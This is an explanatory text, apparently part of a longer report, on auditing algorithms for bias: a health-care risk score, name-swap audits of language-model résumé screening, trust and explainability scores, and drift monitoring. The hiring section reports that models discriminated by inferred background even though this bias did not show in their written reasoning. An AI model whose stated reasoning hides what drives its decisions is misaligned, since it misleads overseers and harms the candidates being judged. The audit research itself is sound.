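Hospitals in the United States have used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It automatically identified those with a risk score above the 97th percentile, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted future health-care costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs because access to care was unequal. Among patients rated as very high risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

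Race was not an input, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score. Matching patients on their past care and spending would probably have missed the problem too, because a Black patient was often sicker than a white patient with the same spending. A causal test could have found it, but only if the auditor had included the effect of race on access to care. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with a measure of health that the algorithm had not been trained to predict, which an auditor who has only the model and the costs can't do.

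Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The figure comes from a simulation in which they swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, follow a common reading and attribute the increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the simulation did not test that change. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions instead of costs, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was 26.7%, compared with 14.1% for a model trained on costs. Choosing a better target helped a great deal, but the gain was much smaller than in the simulation.

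Ragnedda and Ruiu sensibly conclude from the case that an audit should examine who chose the target and why. A model can treat two groups consistently while "competently predicting the wrong thing".

### Whether race or sex can change on its own

Some philosophers and legal scholars reject the idea behind these tests. Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, argues that race is not a separate trait that one could change while leaving the rest of a person intact. Kohler-Hausmann holds that being Black in America consists partly of a social position, including how others treat a person and what they take that person's race to mean. It is unclear what has changed if those facts stay fixed, and unclear how the person is still similar if they all change.

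Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply the argument to causal diagrams in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* A diagram with an arrow from sex to pay relies on modularity, the assumption that the two are separate parts of a mechanism and that an analyst can change one link without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex help to make it the social category it is. Being expected to care for children, for example, may be part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, and not only a result of it. If so, the causal calculation for the refused applicant is based on a mistaken account of what sex is.

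In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart raise the further problem of how to tell whether a counterfactual is true. On a standard philosophical account, "she would have got the loan had she been a man" is true if she gets it in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she is a man. Somebody has to decide which similarities count, such as whether the man should have the same salary, the same starting salary or the same ability. They conclude that social categories often do not allow this kind of manipulation, and that an audit relying on it can mislead.

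Kusner and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. They also consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, since this would make it harder to say that discrimination is real. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues more modestly that causal models make people's assumptions about fairness explicit. But it still requires the models to describe accurately how unfairness spreads through society, and the critics think they fail to do this.

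A stronger reply is to ask a narrower question, such as whether an employer responds differently when an auditor changes the name on a job application. As Kusner and colleagues note, the new name changes the employer's perception of the applicant's race but not the race itself. The experiment makes sense whatever race is, because the auditor can actually change a name. But it can only show whether a decision-maker reacts to a signal of race, not whether a rule about postcodes or past spending is fair. Kohler-Hausmann would add that the auditor needs to understand race as a social category to know which names signal it and why reacting to them would be wrong.

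Another reply is to change the attribute along only some causal routes, which gives a path-specific effect. Hardt and colleagues mention the well-known case of Berkeley, which admitted men at a higher rate overall because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Within departments, women did better. An analyst who considers the choice of department legitimate would hold it fixed and find no discrimination against women, but one who thinks that women were steered away from some departments would count that route as unfair and might reach the opposite conclusion.

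This usefully exposes the moral disagreement, but it doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, because the analyst still has to separate sex from the choice of department before deciding whether the link between them is fair. Their objection is therefore strongest against claims about what would have happened to a particular person, and much weaker against the claim that a model scores the same application differently under two names.

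### Swapping names on job applications

Economists used name swaps to test human employers long before anyone used them on language models. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls for interview than those with Black-sounding names. The method suits language models because the name is part of the input text, so swapping it changes the input, unlike changing a column that a credit model never receives. An auditor can also send the same résumé to a model thousands of times at little cost.

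In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. If a cut-off score decided who was hired, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. An audit that compared applicants only by race could miss some of these differences, because higher scores for Black women would offset lower scores for Black men.

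The format of the task can matter more than the choice of model. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, David Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. Every model preferred the women overall, choosing them in about 57% of cases. Yet when the models rated one résumé at a time, the difference was negligible. A forced choice can make a tiny preference visible, because the model has to pick somebody even when the candidates are equally good. Most models also tended to choose the candidate listed first, so an audit that always listed the men first could have found a bias in their favour.

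In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that instructing models to avoid discrimination removed most of the bias in simple tests. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points despite the anti-discrimination instruction. The differences favoured Black over white candidates and women over men in all the models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

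An and colleagues found a penalty for Black men, while Karvonen and Marks found an advantage for Black candidates. The two audits used different models, prompts and résumés, so each result could be correct for its own setting. Newer models have since replaced those in all three audits, and their biases may differ in size and direction. An employer would learn more about its own screening system by testing it with the prompt and job descriptions it actually uses than by relying on published averages.

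Removing names doesn't solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer a candidate's background from cues such as the college they attended, and that the resulting bias didn't show up in the models' written reasoning. If an employer hides names from its model, a name-swap audit would find no difference, for the same reason that changing "female" to "male" didn't change the lender's decision.

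## The explainability score and the single trust index

Certifai's explainability score uses the same counterfactual explanations as its robustness and fairness scores, but counts how many input features each explanation changes instead of measuring its distance from the original input. The trust index averages all three scores with a measure of performance.

### Counting the changed inputs

According to CognitiveScale's *Explainability and Explanations*, an explanation that changes one input scores 100, and the score falls as more inputs change. The model's score is the average of these scores over the evaluation dataset.

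In ComplAI, De and colleagues sort the explanations into six bins, for one, two, three, four, five and more than five changed inputs:

explainability score = sum over the bins of (weight of the bin × percentage of explanations in it)

The weights decrease from each bin to the next, but De and colleagues don't give their values. If the weights were 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, a model with 60% of its explanations in the first bin, 30% in the second and 10% in the third would score 60 + 24 + 6 = 90.

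The choice of weights can determine which model looks more explainable. Suppose every explanation of one model changes two inputs, while 70% of another model's explanations change one input and the rest change more than five. With the weights above, the first model scores 80 and the other scores 70. If the second bin had a weight of 0.5 instead, the first model's score would drop to 50, while the other's would stay at 70.

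The score also depends on which counterfactual the search finds. The refused applicant's nearest counterfactuals are all at distance 2, but one that changes only the income scores 100, while one that changes both the income and the years scores less. CognitiveScale built its search to favour explanations with few changes, which tends to raise the score. In the earlier comparison on Taiwanese credit card customers, GeCo changed far fewer inputs than the other methods, so switching methods could change a score considerably even if the model stayed the same.

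### A perfect score without understanding

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income, in whole thousands of dollars, is a prime number, and ignores everything else. An applicant with $40,000 needs only $1,000 more, because 41 is prime, but would be refused again at $42,000. Every decision can change through income alone, so a good search would give this model an explainability score of 100. Yet few people who saw a handful of its explanations would work out the rule. A good search would give the same score to any model that uses a single input, however strange its rule.

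CognitiveScale's *Interpret Scan Results* gives a real example of this. A decision tree predicted that a woman with a glucose level of 155 did not have diabetes, but that she would have it if only her glucose were 154. This explanation gets the top score because it changes one input, even though high glucose is normally a sign of diabetes. A logistic regression model predicted that the same woman had diabetes, and its explanation lowered both her glucose and her body mass index. That makes medical sense, but it scores lower because it changes two inputs. CognitiveScale rightly treats the tree's behaviour as a defect, probably caused by overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. A developer could find this defect by reading the explanations, but not from the score.

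The count also ignores the size of each change. One of De and colleagues' examples raises a person's age from 50 to 52 and their body mass index from about 25 to 37. The formula gives this example the same explainability score as one that changes both inputs only slightly.

### What people learn from counterfactual explanations

A common test of whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict its decisions. Researchers who propose new ways of generating counterfactual explanations seldom test them on people. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* reports four experiments with 731 participants. The decisions concerned drinking and driving, a familiar topic for most people, and chemical safety, an unfamiliar one. Participants saw an AI system's inputs, its decision, and an explanation. The causal explanations had the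 form "because you asked for a high amount, your application was refused", and the counterfactual ones described what would have led to a different decision.

In the first experiment, participants rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but the counterfactual explanations did not improve their predictions of the system's decisions any more than the causal ones did. People's sense of being helped is therefore a poor guide to whether they can predict a model. Both kinds of explanation may have helped equally, so this result doesn't show that counterfactual explanations are useless for prediction. In the second experiment, participants made the decisions themselves, and counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy more than causal ones did. Neither experiment compared short explanations with long ones, so neither tests the assumption behind the explainability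 score.

Whether explanations help people notice bias depends partly on the scan's settings. In Certifai's sample scan, the developer prevents the search from changing age or status, so no explanation can show a change in either, even if the model relies heavily on both. This restriction makes sense for advising applicants, who can't become younger, but a reader looking for discrimination would want the search to be able to change both features. If the model uses a proxy such as postcode, the reader also has to know who lives where. And since each explanation concerns one person, it can't show that people in one group would have to change more than those in another to get a different result.

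### Independent tests of commercial tools

American lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, and regulators discourage them from listing more than four. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested tools that could supply those reasons. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, ran the study with researchers at Stanford. Seven companies applied their tools to the same credit models, and the researchers added several open-source tools. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs, and the data were American credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017.

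Each tool had to name the inputs behind the refusals of 3,000 applicants. The researchers checked the answers in two ways:

- They found other applicants who resembled the refused person on the named inputs, and checked whether the model refused them too.
- They improved the named inputs and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell, then did the same with randomly chosen inputs and with inputs closely correlated with the named ones.

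Some tools clearly beat the random and correlated inputs, but others did no better than random choice. The reliable tools all used a version of SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs, and picked the inputs that raised the predicted risk most. Other tools ranked inputs by the absolute size of their SHAP values, or used a version of LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. These tools did well on simple models but performed poorly on complex ones. Ranking by absolute size can wrongly include an input that counted strongly in the applicant's favour among the reasons for refusing them.

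The reliable tools mostly agreed once the researchers grouped related inputs, such as mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. Grouping also matters for explainability scores. If one lender records late payments in a single column and another uses three, the same improvement in an applicant's record may count as one change for the first lender and three for the second.

Blattner and colleagues also asked the companies for changes that could plausibly get an applicant approved within a year. For complex models, changing a few inputs was often not enough unless the changes were impractically large, because each of the hundreds of inputs contributes little. A counterfactual search on such a model therefore returns either many small changes or a few large ones. An explainability score is higher for the few large changes, which may be less useful as advice.

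When the researchers dropped the few inputs that the tools had identified as contributing most to differences between groups, fairness hardly improved and the predictions became significantly worse. Automated methods that accounted for fairness while building the model offered much better trade-offs.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the study can only compare the tools with each other and with the random and correlated inputs. It did not test Certifai. Blattner and colleagues knew of no other public, independent evaluation of commercial tools for this purpose. A later paper, *Unlocking the Black Box* (2025), evaluates SHAP and LIME on loans from Prosper Marketplace, a peer-to-peer lender, but both are open-source methods, not commercial products.

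### Three trust indexes

CognitiveScale's *AI Trust Index* defines the index, called ATX, as a weighted average of four scores. With weights w₁ to w₄:

ATX = (w₁ × performance + w₂ × robustness + w₃ × fairness + w₄ × explainability) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

The weights are equal by default, and the user can set any of them to zero. Only one measure of performance counts towards the index, and the user can enter its value instead of having Certifai calculate it. None of the four scores measures the risks from non-compliance, poor data quality or privacy breaches, although CognitiveScale says that the index captures them.

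ComplAI's version, the trust factor, works the same way but can add a fifth score for how well the model withstands drift. De and colleagues let experts in the field where the model will operate choose the weights, and use equal weights in their own experiments.

*A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models*, by Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues, offers an academic alternative. It converts 23 measures to a scale from 1 to 5, averages them into four scores, and then averages those into a single score. The explainability score depends on properties such as the model's type and size, and does not use counterfactuals.

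| Index | Scores it averages | Scale | Default or experimental weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifai | Performance, robustness, fairness, explainability | 0 to 100 | Equal |
| ComplAI | The same four, plus drift | 0 to 100 | Equal |
| Huertas Celdran and colleagues | Fairness, explainability, robustness, accountability | 1 to 5 | Equal |

The last index leaves out performance. In the published example, two models classify cyberattacks on small networked devices, and the less accurate one gets the higher trust score. It has a trust score of 3.1 and an accuracy of 0.85, while the other has a trust score of 2.5 and an accuracy of 0.87. Just over half of the gap in trust scores comes from accountability, where the higher-scoring model did better because its developers had standardised the training data and kept 20% of the data for testing instead of 10%. A larger test set gives better evidence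 about a model, but it doesn't make the model's decisions more trustworthy.

The two models' fairness scores in this example don't measure the same thing. The winner's score of 2.8 averages measures of underfitting, overfitting and class balance, none of which compares groups of people. The other model's score also includes two comparisons between groups. A reader who saw only 3.1 and 2.5 could not tell that the fairness scores differed in this way.

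### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose a bank has to choose between two models:

| Model | Performance | Fairness | Explainability | Robustness | Index, equal weights | Index, fairness counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 40 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 64 |
| Q | 70 | 70 | 70 | 68 | 69.5 | 69.6 |

P scores higher with equal weights, which give fairness 25% of the total. If the other three scores keep equal weights, Q scores higher once fairness has more than about 26.2%, and clearly higher if fairness counts twice as much as each of the others. It would be hard to justify choosing 25% over 27%.

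In CognitiveScale's own loan example, the top-ranked model depends on how the scores are weighted. A neural network comes first with equal weights, and a logistic regression comes first if performance counts more and explainability less. A support vector machine comes first on performance alone, but it has the lowest fairness score and places three times as much burden on divorced men as on married men.

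De and colleagues' results for medical insurance also depend on the weights. Their neural network has the worst fairness score of four models, 63.06, and the best trust factor, 88.28. In ComplAI, that fairness score means the net number of flipped decisions was about 37% of a group. If fairness had double the weight, the network would fall from first place to third.

### What the average takes for granted

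A weighted average lets a gain on one score offset a loss on another. With equal weights, ten more points for explainability cancel out ten fewer for fairness, although the applicants the model treats unfairly don't benefit from the shorter explanations. High scores elsewhere can also offset poor performance. On a dataset of vehicle prices, one of De and colleagues' models scored 13 for performance, which means it accounted for little of the variation in prices. Its trust factor was still 76.32, because it scored more than 90 for explainability, robustness and drift.

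Averaging also assumes that a point means the same on every scale. CognitiveScale converts distances to a robustness score with a non-linear function, and it could have chosen a different function for any of the scores. Suppose it squared each fairness score and divided by 100. Models would still be scored from 0 to 100 and ranked in the same order on fairness, but P's 40 would become 16 and Q's 70 would become 49. With equal weights, Q's average would now be higher than P's, at 64.25 to 64.

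Equal weights don't give the scores equal influence either. In the insurance experiment, the four models' robustness scores run from 3.20 to 89.46, while their explainability scores run only from 93.65 to 98.49. Robustness therefore has a large effect on the ranking and explainability has almost none.

Readers also can't tell from an average whether one of its components is scored backwards. De and colleagues' formula gives a high drift score to models that withstand drift well, but their discussion describes the neural network, which scored 98.65, as highly susceptible to drift. If the discussion is right, this weakness raised the network's trust factor. The mistake is probably in the discussion.

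Someone has to justify the weights in a single trust index. De and colleagues suggest that a model for predicting disease should put more weight on explainability and fairness than a model that predicts which customers will leave. That is sensible but doesn't determine the exact weights. Huertas Celdran and colleagues acknowledge that converting measures to scores can involve arbitrary decisions, and let users adjust both the conversion and the weights. Collibra's *Edit the AI trust score settings* describes a current commercial product in which an administrator chooses the weights and the ranges that count as low, medium and high. A model's rating could therefore move from orange to green without any change to the model.

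Small differences may also be noise. In CognitiveScale's *Interpret Scan Results for Data Scientists*, a simulated model has a fairness score of 41.8, with bounds of 27.0 and 56.1. Moving from one bound to the other would change an equally weighted index by about 7 points, fourteen times P's lead over Q. P and Q have the same total for performance, fairness and explainability (210), so P leads only because it scores 2 points higher on robustness. A genetic search that stopped slightly too early could produce that difference.

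### Ranking candidates or setting minimums

The best argument for an index is that developers have to choose between models somehow. A team with dozens of candidates can't debate each one at length, and if it compares them only on accuracy, it implicitly gives fairness and robustness zero weight. An index makes the trade-off explicit and the same for every model. Henderson and colleagues intend Certifai mainly for this kind of comparison, where the dataset, search and settings can be the same for every model.

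This is a reasonable defence of using the index to shorten a list of models, particularly if the team fixes the weights before seeing the scores, but a much weaker defence of using it to choose the final model. A model that leads on every score, as the logistic regression does in CognitiveScale's diabetes example, wins under any weights, so the index adds nothing. When different models lead on different scores, the winner depends on the weights. A team that uses an index should therefore report how much the weights can change before a different model wins. For P and Q, that would show that the ranking is fragile.

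The defence also doesn't cover using the index like a credit score that outsiders can interpret without knowing the settings. A bank and an insurer may both score 70 using different datasets, groups, search constraints and weights.

Minimum scores prevent a high score on one measure from offsetting a low score on another. In ComplAI's release check, the person responsible for the product sets a minimum for each score before developers build the models. The software then scans every candidate model and blocks any that scores below any minimum. If every minimum is 60, P fails because its fairness score is 40, however accurate it is, and Q passes.

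But someone also has to justify the minimums. In the insurance experiment, the support vector machine and the neural network would pass if the minimum were 60 on every score, although the neural network's fairness score is 63.06. If the minimum were 70, all four models would fail. CognitiveScale declines to recommend minimums for robustness or fairness, noting that an accuracy of 80% may be good for one purpose and unacceptable for another. Leaving the choice to the user is honest, but readers learn little from "passed" unless the report also gives the minimums.

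If the minimum score is 60, a model that scores 59.9 fails and one that scores 60.1 passes, even if another scan could easily reverse the two. A stricter check would require the score's lower bound to meet the minimum. In CognitiveScale's simulated example, a model whose outcomes were unrelated to group membership scored 93.0 for fairness, with a lower bound of 80.4. Under this check, it would pass a minimum of 80 but fail a minimum of 85, so the bank might need a larger evaluation dataset before it could approve even a fair model.

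## Monitoring a model after deployment

A model that meets every minimum score at release can still perform poorly a year later because different people apply, the economy changes, or the software that supplies the model's inputs develops a fault. Companies therefore monitor their models by repeating some of the measurements while the models make real decisions.

### The monitoring loop

The lender from the earlier examples might go through these steps every week:

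1. Log every application and decision, and later add whether the borrower repaid.
2. Sample recent applications, or take all of them if there are few.
3. Compute the measures of interest, such as approval rates, average income and the robustness score.
4. Compare them with a reference, such as the training data or a period when the model worked well.
5. Alert someone if the difference exceeds a threshold.
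6. Investigate the cause, then repair the data, retrain the model or leave it alone.

CognitiveScale's *Monitoring Dashboard* describes charts in Certifai that compare new datasets with the training data and show changes in the inputs or in the model's predictions. ComplAI also rescans live models and checks their scores against the minimums used in the release check.

A counterfactual score depends only on the model, the dataset and the settings of the search. CognitiveScale designed each Certifai scan to run on a single curated dataset. If the lender repeats a scan every month on the same file with the same settings, the score can change only if the model does, apart from random variation in the genetic search. Repeating the scan is therefore a good way to detect that a supplier has updated a model without announcing it. It can't detect a change in the applicants, because the file still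 contains the old ones.

The score can change on a new file even if the model hasn't, because the new applicants may be closer to the decision boundary or further from it. A lender with both a retrained model and new applicants can separate the two effects by scanning the old model on the new file and the new model on the old file.

### Changed applicants, changed outcomes and faulty data

Feature drift is a change in the inputs. For example, a new branch near a university may bring the lender younger applicants with short job histories. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, as when a recession makes the same kinds of applicants default more often.

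A fault in the data can look like a real change in users' behavior. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded activity falls, users may be losing interest, and more of them will leave. Alternatively, the software may have failed to match some users with their activity records and filled the gaps with zeros. Those users are as active as before and no more likely to leave. The model may need retraining if users have lost interest, but a matching failure needs to be repaired instead.

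The size of a change also doesn't reliably indicate how much it harms a model's performance. Leest and colleagues point out that a model may perform almost as well when a whole group of columns goes missing, yet much worse when another input arrives slightly late.

### ComplAI's drift score

ComplAI looks for drift by checking whether the same inputs still matter most. De and colleagues measure an input's importance by how often it changes across the counterfactual explanations. They rank the inputs on the training data, rank them again on newer data, and compare the two rankings:

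drift score = DCG of the new ranking ÷ DCG of the training ranking

DCG = sum over positions i of (importance of the input in position i ÷ log₂(i + 1))

DCG stands for discounted cumulative gain, and the logarithm makes the top positions count most. For example, if a model has three inputs, income might change in 60% of the explanations on the training data, years in the job in 30% and loan amount in 10%. With these percentages as the importances, the DCG of the training ranking is 60 ÷ 1 + 30 ÷ 1.585 + 10 ÷ 2 = 83.9. If income and years in the job swap places on the new data, the DCG falls to 72.9 and the drift score is 72.9 ÷ 83.9 = 0.87. ComplAI raises an alert when the score falls below a threshold.

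The threshold is hard to choose. The lowest score this model can get is 0.70, which occurs when the entire ranking reverses and the DCG is 58.9, so a threshold of 0.65 would never trigger an alert. The score also doesn't change when the shares change but their order stays the same. If the three shares moved from 60, 30 and 10 to 35, 33 and 32, the score would stay at 1.

A more serious problem is that the model's accuracy can fall sharply without affecting the score. Suppose a bank tests a model by lending to all 1,000 of one year's applicants, 500 of whom the model would approve. Of those 500, 450 repay, and of the other 500, 450 default, so the model is right about 90% of applicants. Then the region's largest employer announces that it will close. The next 1,000 applicants have the same recorded incomes and job histories, but only 100 of the 500 whom the model would approve repay. If 450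 of the other 500 again default, accuracy falls to 55%.

The model receives the same inputs in both years and makes the same decisions. A search with the same settings and random choices finds the same explanations, so the importance ranking doesn't change and the drift score is a perfect 1. The robustness, burden and explainability scores don't change either.

De and colleagues tested the drift score by adding random noise to the inputs of a medical insurance dataset, a test that doesn't check for this kind of failure. They report each model's performance only on the noisy data. The support vector machine had the lowest drift score (85.23) and the lowest performance (61.94), but these results don't show whether the noise made it perform worse.

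### Outcomes the lender never sees

To notice the collapse, the bank needs to know who repaid. Borrowers may take months to default, and refused applicants never get the chance.

The share of applications with no outcome can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, an American online lender that issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications in 2012, so about 86% of the applications have no outcome. The inputs also aren't fully comparable, because the file gives the amount that rejected applicants requested but may give a reduced amount for issued loans.

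*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The default rate among all applicants would be 1.7% if every refused applicant would have repaid, and 60.8% if none would have. The bank's records can't narrow this range without an assumption about the people it refused.

Many lenders test their models only on applicants they accepted. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures how misleading this is, using loans that the lender Monedo had approved at random. The outcomes of those loans represent all applicants, including those Monedo would normally refuse. The researchers estimated each model's AUC, the probability that it rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. Estimates from accepted applicants had a typical error of 0.123, which is large given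 that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Their alternative, Bayesian evaluation, reduced the error to 0.011. It works as follows:

1. Give each refused applicant a probability of default, for example from the lender's current model.
2. Draw a random outcome for each of them using these probabilities.
3. Compute the AUC over accepted and refused applicants together.
4. Repeat many times and average the results.

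In a simulation, tests on accepted applicants suggested that about 1.4% of the applicants a new model approved would default, but the true rate was about 21%. Bayesian evaluation roughly halved the typical error, to about 9 percentage points.

Bayesian evaluation works best when the lender's past decisions depended only on recorded information. A loan officer who refuses people because of a court judgment that isn't in the file breaks this condition. In simulations with many such refusals, Bayesian evaluation became less accurate, although its estimates were still closer to the truth than those that ignored the refused applicants. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) relies on the same condition in its method for moving a model to a new population when past decisions also determined which outcomes are available. On hospital records, its estimates were more accurate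 than those of methods that handle only the change in population or only the missing outcomes.

Lenders can also use guessed outcomes to retrain a model, which is called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues found that it had only modest potential. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who warn that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise a model's accuracy while its recall, the share of relevant cases it finds, collapses.

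The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the people whom the model would refuse, as Monedo did. Some will default, so this evidence costs the lender money. But the same sample would also show how many refused people in each group were qualified, which the lender needs to know to calculate social burden.

### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

A lender that can't wait for outcomes can try to estimate the model's current accuracy from older cases with known outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that new inputs without outcomes can reveal feature drift but not concept drift, so any estimate of lost accuracy needs a further assumption.

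Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed but that people with the same inputs still have the same chance of each outcome. Suppose the model is right about 95% of applicants with long job histories and 70% of those with short ones. If 80% of applicants have long histories, its accuracy is 90%. If the two groups later become equal in size, importance weighting gives more weight to the old cases with short histories, and the estimated accuracy falls to 82.5%.

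*FlipTest* uses optimal transport to match men with women. The same method can match current records with old ones and assign the old records' outcomes to the current ones. This assumes that the records have changed but the people haven't, for example when a data fault replaces real values with zeros.

Leest and colleagues tested both methods on real data from a streaming service, with simulated changes. They estimated the F1 score, which is high only if the model flags most of the subscribers who leave and most of the subscribers it flags do leave. The table gives the average error of each method's estimates and the error from assuming that the F1 score had not changed.

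| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records became zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption matched the cause. When both changes occurred, assuming no change worked better than either method. Leest and colleagues therefore suggest logging faults where they arise, for instance by recording whether the software found each user's activity. An engineer can then reproduce the fault on old cases with known outcomes and reweight those cases to match the current population. This generally improved the estimates in tests with simulated faults. A fault that nobody logs would still look like a change in the population.

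Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the deployed model's error on each case. They use old data to choose a cut-off for these predictions that separates large errors from small ones, then raise an alarm if the predicted error exceeds it in too many new cases. The second model only has to rank most cases roughly correctly, which is easier than predicting the exact error.

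They tried this on four real datasets, covering house prices, bicycle rentals, home-equity credit and health. To create weak spots, they removed many cases of one kind from the training data, such as 80% of those with an above-median value on some input, and later reintroduced them. The second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but it caught between 40% and 90% of the large ones. Usually fewer than a quarter of the cases it flagged were false positives, though the share sometimes reached 40%.

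These experiments suit the method because the difficult cases can be recognised from their inputs. The method would miss the employer's closure, since it predicts the same error whenever the inputs are the same. Its guarantee against false alarms also requires that cases with small errors exceed the cut-off no more often than in the old data.

Results on images also support cautious use. *Suitability Filter* (2025) consistently detected drops in accuracy on real datasets when the inputs had shifted, the kind of change it assumes. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), the error depended heavily on the choice of estimator. For one set of artificial shifts on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the average error in estimated sensitivity and precision ranged from 8.5 to 42.4 percentage points across estimators.

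### False alarms from repeated tests

Suppose the lender tests every week whether its model approves men and women at different rates, and raises an alarm if the result is significant at the 5% level. If the model is fair and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

This test alone would give two or three false alarms a year on average. If the lender also tested 20 inputs for drift every week, it should expect about 52 more a year, and staff may well start to ignore the alarms.

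One remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. Dividing 5% by 52 gives a significance level of about 0.1% per test, which keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%. But the lender has to decide the number of tests in advance and will take longer to notice a real problem.

Sequential tests let the lender check after every case and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Amoukou and colleagues build on one by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which computes a lower limit for the model's average error since deployment. With high probability, this limit holds at every moment. The lender raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit for the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needs the outcome of every case, so Amoukou and colleagues replaced the true errors with predicted ones.

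Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, give a sequential test for fairness. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that the model favours men. In each round, the auditor draws one man and one woman at random and multiplies the sceptic's money by:

1 + λ × (man's decision − woman's decision)

An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the sceptic chooses the stake λ before seeing the decisions. With a stake of 0.2, the sceptic's money grows by 20% if the model approves only the man, shrinks by 20% if it approves only the woman, and otherwise stays the same.

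If the model approves both groups at the same rate, gains and losses are equally likely, so no betting strategy can make money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the sceptic has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore check after every round and declare the model unfair if the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the model's whole life.

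Suppose the model approves 70% of men and 60% of women. It approves only the man in 28% of rounds and only the woman in 18%. With a stake of 0.2, the money typically grows by about 1.1% per round and reaches $20 after roughly 275 rounds. In the actual method, the stake starts at zero and adjusts to earlier results, so the sceptic can also learn to bet on women. The number of rounds grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap makes detection take about four times as long.

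Chugg and colleagues compared betting with a conventional test on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating the conventional test on each new batch without a correction produced far too many false alarms. With a correction, it was usually slower than betting. They also switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 rounds, and betting still detected the change sooner than the corrected test. (They give the gap in the census data as about 1.1, which is impossible for predictions between 0 and 1, so a decimal point may be in the wrong place.)

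Given enough data, the test will detect even a trivial gap, so an auditor may prefer the version that ignores gaps below a chosen size. Missing outcomes also limit the test. It can compare approval rates using decisions alone, but to compare rates among people who would repay, the auditor has to know who they are.

In principle, an auditor could use the same bet to monitor burden by scaling each person's distance from approval to between 0 and 1. An alarm could then mean that the model treats the groups differently or that the counterfactual search does worse for one of them. A large lender would also want to monitor many branches or groups together. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) addresses this problem by extending the betting approach to several streams of data.

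### What practitioners lack

Better statistics don't show a lender which changes are large enough to matter or how to respond to them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4, collects complaints about such gaps for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. The report concentrates on generative AI, but many of its findings apply equally to credit models.

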